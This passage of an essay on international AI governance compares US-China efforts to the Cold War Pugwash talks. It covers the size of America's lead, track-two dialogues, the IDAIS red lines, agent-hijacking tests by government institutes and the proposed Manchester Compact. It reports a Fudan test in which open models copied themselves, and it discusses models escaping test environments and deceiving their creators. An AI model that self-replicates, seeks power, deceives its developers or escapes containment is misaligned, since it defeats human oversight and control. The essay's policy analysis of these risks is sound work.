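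Amodei wanted stronger oversight from the start. According to 张 (2026), in *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信*, he called for an independent agency, like the one that regulates American aviation, that could test frontier models and block their release. Both plans focus on release and would leave earlier research largely unchecked.

FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it and a government commission supervises it. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have neither mandatory membership nor government supervision. It could run the voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal, but only Congress or a regulator with the necessary powers could make the tests compulsory.

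## Can professional networks reach across rival countries?

A test required for selling AI in the United States would not bind a Chinese laboratory that sold nothing there. If every American company stopped its most advanced research and Chinese companies continued, the Chinese companies would eventually catch up, and the American government would have to choose between letting the research resume and falling behind. Restraint in one country therefore delays the most advanced research by roughly the length of that country's lead.

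### The length of the lead

On 3 December 2026 the lead was about three months by one public measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of the best model whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days earlier. If every American company halted for six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, that would use up nearly half of such a lead.

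Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private tests. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can train a model on public questions. The gap may widen. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes how the American government and AI companies clamped down in November on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a nine-month lag.

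All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic had a model in July that it used only internally, and Chinese companies may have such models too, so the gap in research could be longer or shorter than three months. The figures also measure how fast a follower reaches a level that others have already passed. A Chinese company that learns from American models would have less to learn from during an American pause, and might need much more than three months to overtake its American rivals.

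China is much further behind in computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs of cooling equipment to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has the power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

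A company can evidently come close to the best public models with much less hardware, but it would have more trouble running thousands of AI systems as researchers at once. The American lead could therefore grow if AI automates research. A longer lead would let American companies pause for longer, but it would also make it harder to persuade Chinese officials to join a pause, because they could reasonably suspect that the pause was meant to keep China in second place.

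### Pugwash

Scientists faced a similar problem in the Cold War. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. In July 1957, twenty-two people from ten countries, most of them physicists, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one, Zhou Peiyuan, from China. They attended as individuals and talked in private, and their successors have met regularly since.

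The talks reached governments mainly through participants who also had access to political leaders. Jerome Wiesner went to the Moscow conference of 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. Senior Soviet delegates held high office in the Academy of Sciences and could report to the Communist Party's leadership.

In 1962 the American and Soviet governments wanted to ban nuclear tests but disagreed about how to detect underground explosions. At the London conference that September, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations that would record tremors without foreign inspectors living on site. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. Khrushchev had gathered from informal conversations that this would be enough, but the Americans wanted at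 least seven inspections. In 1963 the governments settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could check without entering each other's territory. The scientists' proposal had reached a head of government within three months, but the treaty did not use it, and imprecise informal conversations had contributed to the misunderstanding about inspections.

Admirers also credit Pugwash with helping to prepare the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), the ABM Treaty (1972), the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993). Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

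Historians are more cautious, partly because much of the early testimony came from participants. Governments had their own experts and negotiators, and the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout both pushed them towards the test ban. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American case on missile defence at a summit in 1967, three years after American scientists had put it to their Soviet colleagues. The Soviet position later changed, but the delay makes it hard to give the scientists most of the credit. The experts Adler studied could also get a hearing from their own government without Pugwash.

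The Academy chose the Soviet delegates, the Party approved them, and in formal sessions they usually kept to the official line. Western officials at first suspected that Pugwash was a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. Some delegates spoke more frankly over dinner, though an American listener could not easily tell a private opinion from a message that Moscow wanted to send. This control made the delegates' statements weaker evidence of what Soviet scientists believed, but a better clue to what the Soviet government might accept.

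Scientists later moved from discussion to monitoring. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy to place American seismometers near the main Soviet test site, and the equipment was running within months. Moscow had long resisted foreign monitoring on its territory, but it allowed this before any treaty required it. However, the Soviet military insisted that the Americans switch off the instruments during Soviet tests, so the scientists could demonstrate their method, but the state decided what they could record.

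China's absence from Pugwash is the part of its history most relevant to AI. Chinese scientists stopped attending after 1960 and did not return until 1985. In between, China built nuclear weapons. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. Politics explains both the absence and the weapons, but Pugwash provided no channel to Beijing during those years.

### What track-two talks can do

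Diplomats use the term "track-two dialogues" for unofficial talks between experts from rival countries on matters their governments cannot negotiate or are not yet negotiating. Track one is official diplomacy.

Such talks can build a shared vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who agrees to AI *anquan* may be thinking of hackers or political stability, while an American is thinking of a model that escapes control. Experts who work out definitions beforehand can help negotiators avoid signing a text that each side reads differently.

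They can also test proposals with little diplomatic risk. A retired general can suggest a limit on AI in nuclear command without revealing a negotiating position, as an official would. American and Chinese experts discussed this subject for several years in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue probably made the wording easier to agree on. It may not have been necessary, because the United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022, and the agreement required China to give up nothing it was known to want.

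Finally, unofficial participants can carry messages when governments are barely talking. In 1967 two Frenchmen whom Henry Kissinger knew through Pugwash delivered an American proposal to Ho Chi Minh in Hanoi, but the war continued.

### The AI counterparts

Scientists, governments and companies have set up several channels that help monitor or restrain frontier AI research, but only some include both of the leading countries.

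| Channel | Who takes part | From the United States | From China |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists, as individuals | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus | Academics, officials and company researchers | Yes | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Independent experts, with advisers whom governments nominate | Experts, but no government adviser | Experts and a government adviser |
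| NAAIMES | Government institutes | Yes | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, as individuals | Experts, though the government opposed their appointment | Experts, with government support |
| AI Safety Commitments | Companies | No | Yes |

#### The International Dialogues and their red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest counterpart to Pugwash. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

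In Beijing the scientists agreed on red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek to increase its power improperly, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its creators. In Venice they asked states to support safety institutes, emergency preparations and research on verification (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). Under their proposed "Safety Assurance Framework", developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines (Noema, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*).

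The red lines soon influenced research. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that it had tested two open models against the scientists' red line on self-replication. Given suitable software and instructions, Meta's model made a working copy of itself in half of the trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Neither company withdrew its model. The test did not show that either model could escape, because the copies stayed on undefended computers that the team controlled.

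A harder test of the lines came in 2026, when OpenAI's model Astra received a Critical rating for cybersecurity. That rating describes an ability close to the one the scientists wanted to rule out, but OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and continued.

The dialogues had some influence in China through their members. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions, including one that Yao leads, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the government institutes abroad. The same circle of experts helped create it, though they needed official approval.

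In September 2025 campaigners took the red lines to the United Nations, where they launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. A year later, governance experts used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. By early December governments had not agreed on such a limit.

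#### Shared research and shared evidence

The Singapore Consensus requires less of its supporters. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the first edition, from 2025, as the shared priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. They divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. At the AI summit in India in early 2026, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo named an update and better testing tools as priorities for the following year, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), came out in July. It has sections on assessing the risk of losing control and on secure testing facilities, and also arranges the priorities by policy area.

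Singapore's government has thus kept the process going. It is hard to find a laboratory that changed its research because of the list, since many of the people who wrote it were already doing the work. The list's main value may be that it gives Chinese and American researchers subjects they can discuss without having to justify the choice.

The International AI Safety Report has more formal backing, because the governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned it. For the second edition, published in February 2026, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the experts decided what to write (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Singer also convenes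 track-two dialogues, and such overlaps are common. Bengio, who chairs the report, led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice, which is the clearest way for this circle of scientists to influence binding rules.

China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. The United States did not, though it had nominated one for the first edition. The country with the most capable models therefore has the weakest official tie to the main shared report on their risks, although American scientists helped write it and American officials can still read it.

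The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task and wider membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to write an annual summary of the evidence, without prescribing policy. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports some 1,500 submissions to the consultations for that summer's meetings, but the United States sent only working-level officials. The panel is too new for anyone to trace a decision to it. Because it is independent of Washington, poorer countries may accept its findings more readily, but Washington may also find them easier to ignore.

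#### Government institutes without China

The members of NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, test real models, so their work has had practical results beyond the network's testing guidance. In 2025 the British and American institutes separately found ways to hijack an OpenAI agent, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities. But China has never belonged to the network. The American institute has tested Chinese models too, and in September 2025 it published an assessment of DeepSeek that stressed security flaws and political censorship. Chinese engineers could learn something from that assessment, but they would be unlikely to see it as cooperation.

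Scholefield and colleagues want such a network to have the power to pause projects. Even with that power, today's members would have no authority over a project in Shanghai.

#### Promises by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments under an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and disclose more about how they manage risk. Western companies had made much the same promises to the Biden White House a year earlier, so the practice had spread to China without the organisations behind it.

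The Chinese commitments leave out the most demanding part, a threshold at which a company must stop. The Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI did sign the Seoul commitments, which include such a threshold, but none of them was among the twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. Moonshot also released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, which no later agreement can undo. Amazon did the same with its model Ergo on 1 December, so the practice is not limited to China.

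### From unofficial talks to official ones

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to resume talks about AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). By September, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping (Atlantic Council, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). Officials held a first session that month as part of the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

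The leaders' summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

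Alarm about AI incidents and the leaders' politics explain the timing better than any scientists' meeting. This fits Kalish's finding that the AI safety community had no lasting influence in either country up to 2024. Experts could still help with the unfinished channel. Someone has to decide whether a model that leaves its test environment for ten minutes counts as an incident, what the warning should contain and how the recipient can check it. Engineers who have investigated such escapes in both countries are better placed than trade negotiators to draft those rules.

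### Two objections

Some critics doubt that scientists can speak freely when their governments control their careers. The Chinese state funds or supervises most of the institutions involved, and in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. American scientists are freer to criticise their government, but they need visas for their foreign colleagues and must obey export controls and keep company secrets. Officials on both sides may also treat meetings as a source of intelligence. The former American officials whom Chow cites defended the talks as a way to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument would give a Chinese security service a good reason to keep its scientists at home.

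The history of Pugwash suggests that people with ties to the state are useful because they can reach it. A completely independent Chinese scientist might be more candid but have nobody in government to report to. But because people with state ties are not independent, outsiders should give little weight to a joint statement that requires no sacrifice from either government. They should give more weight to actions that a cautious official would normally forbid, such as letting foreigners install seismometers. No AI dialogue has yet produced anything similar, such as visits by Chinese and American engineers to each other's data centres.

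A second worry is that safety methods can also make AI more capable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it then made chatbots useful enough to sell. Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities can also serve both purposes, because a developer who learns what a model can do may find a new product. An American who shares such work with a Chinese colleague might shrink the American lead that would make a pause possible.

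Researchers can respond to this objection by choosing what to share. Definitions of an incident, ways to contain a model during a test and ways to check whether a data centre is running a forbidden training job add little to anyone's capabilities. American officials made a similar judgement in the 1960s about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They described the idea in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Better containment may still encourage a laboratory to run experiments it would otherwise consider too dangerous. The objection is weak for verification tools, which a treaty with inspections would need most. It is much stronger for research on making models follow instructions, which is a large part of safety research.

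### The Manchester Compact

Britain has offered a test of whether expert agreement can move states. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

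- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Experts played an unusually direct part in this. The AI Security Institute briefed Burnham on the danger of AI that improves itself, and he spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the announcement. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. In Adler's terms, a politician selected an idea that a professional network supplied.

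The other members are harder to persuade. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Burnham's pitch for Britain as an honest broker. Unlike NAAIMES, the G20 includes both China and the United States, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating commitments and carrying them out, even when the commitments are non-binding and however many companies and experts take part. It also finds that international texts tend to present AI as inevitable. Governments that assume this will find it easier to agree on managing AI than on stopping any part of it.

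A signed document alone would therefore prove little. China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm, and their companies kept racing. The Compact would be stronger evidence if its final text banned a kind of research, such as letting AI improve itself without human approval, and if both governments accepted outside checks on it. The draft guardrails include neither a ban nor outside checks, though the institute's standards could add detail.

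Britain could also strengthen its negotiating position by regulating its own companies first. Instead, it has decided to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That spares British companies a rule their rivals don't face, but it asks other governments to accept limits that Britain has not yet put into law.
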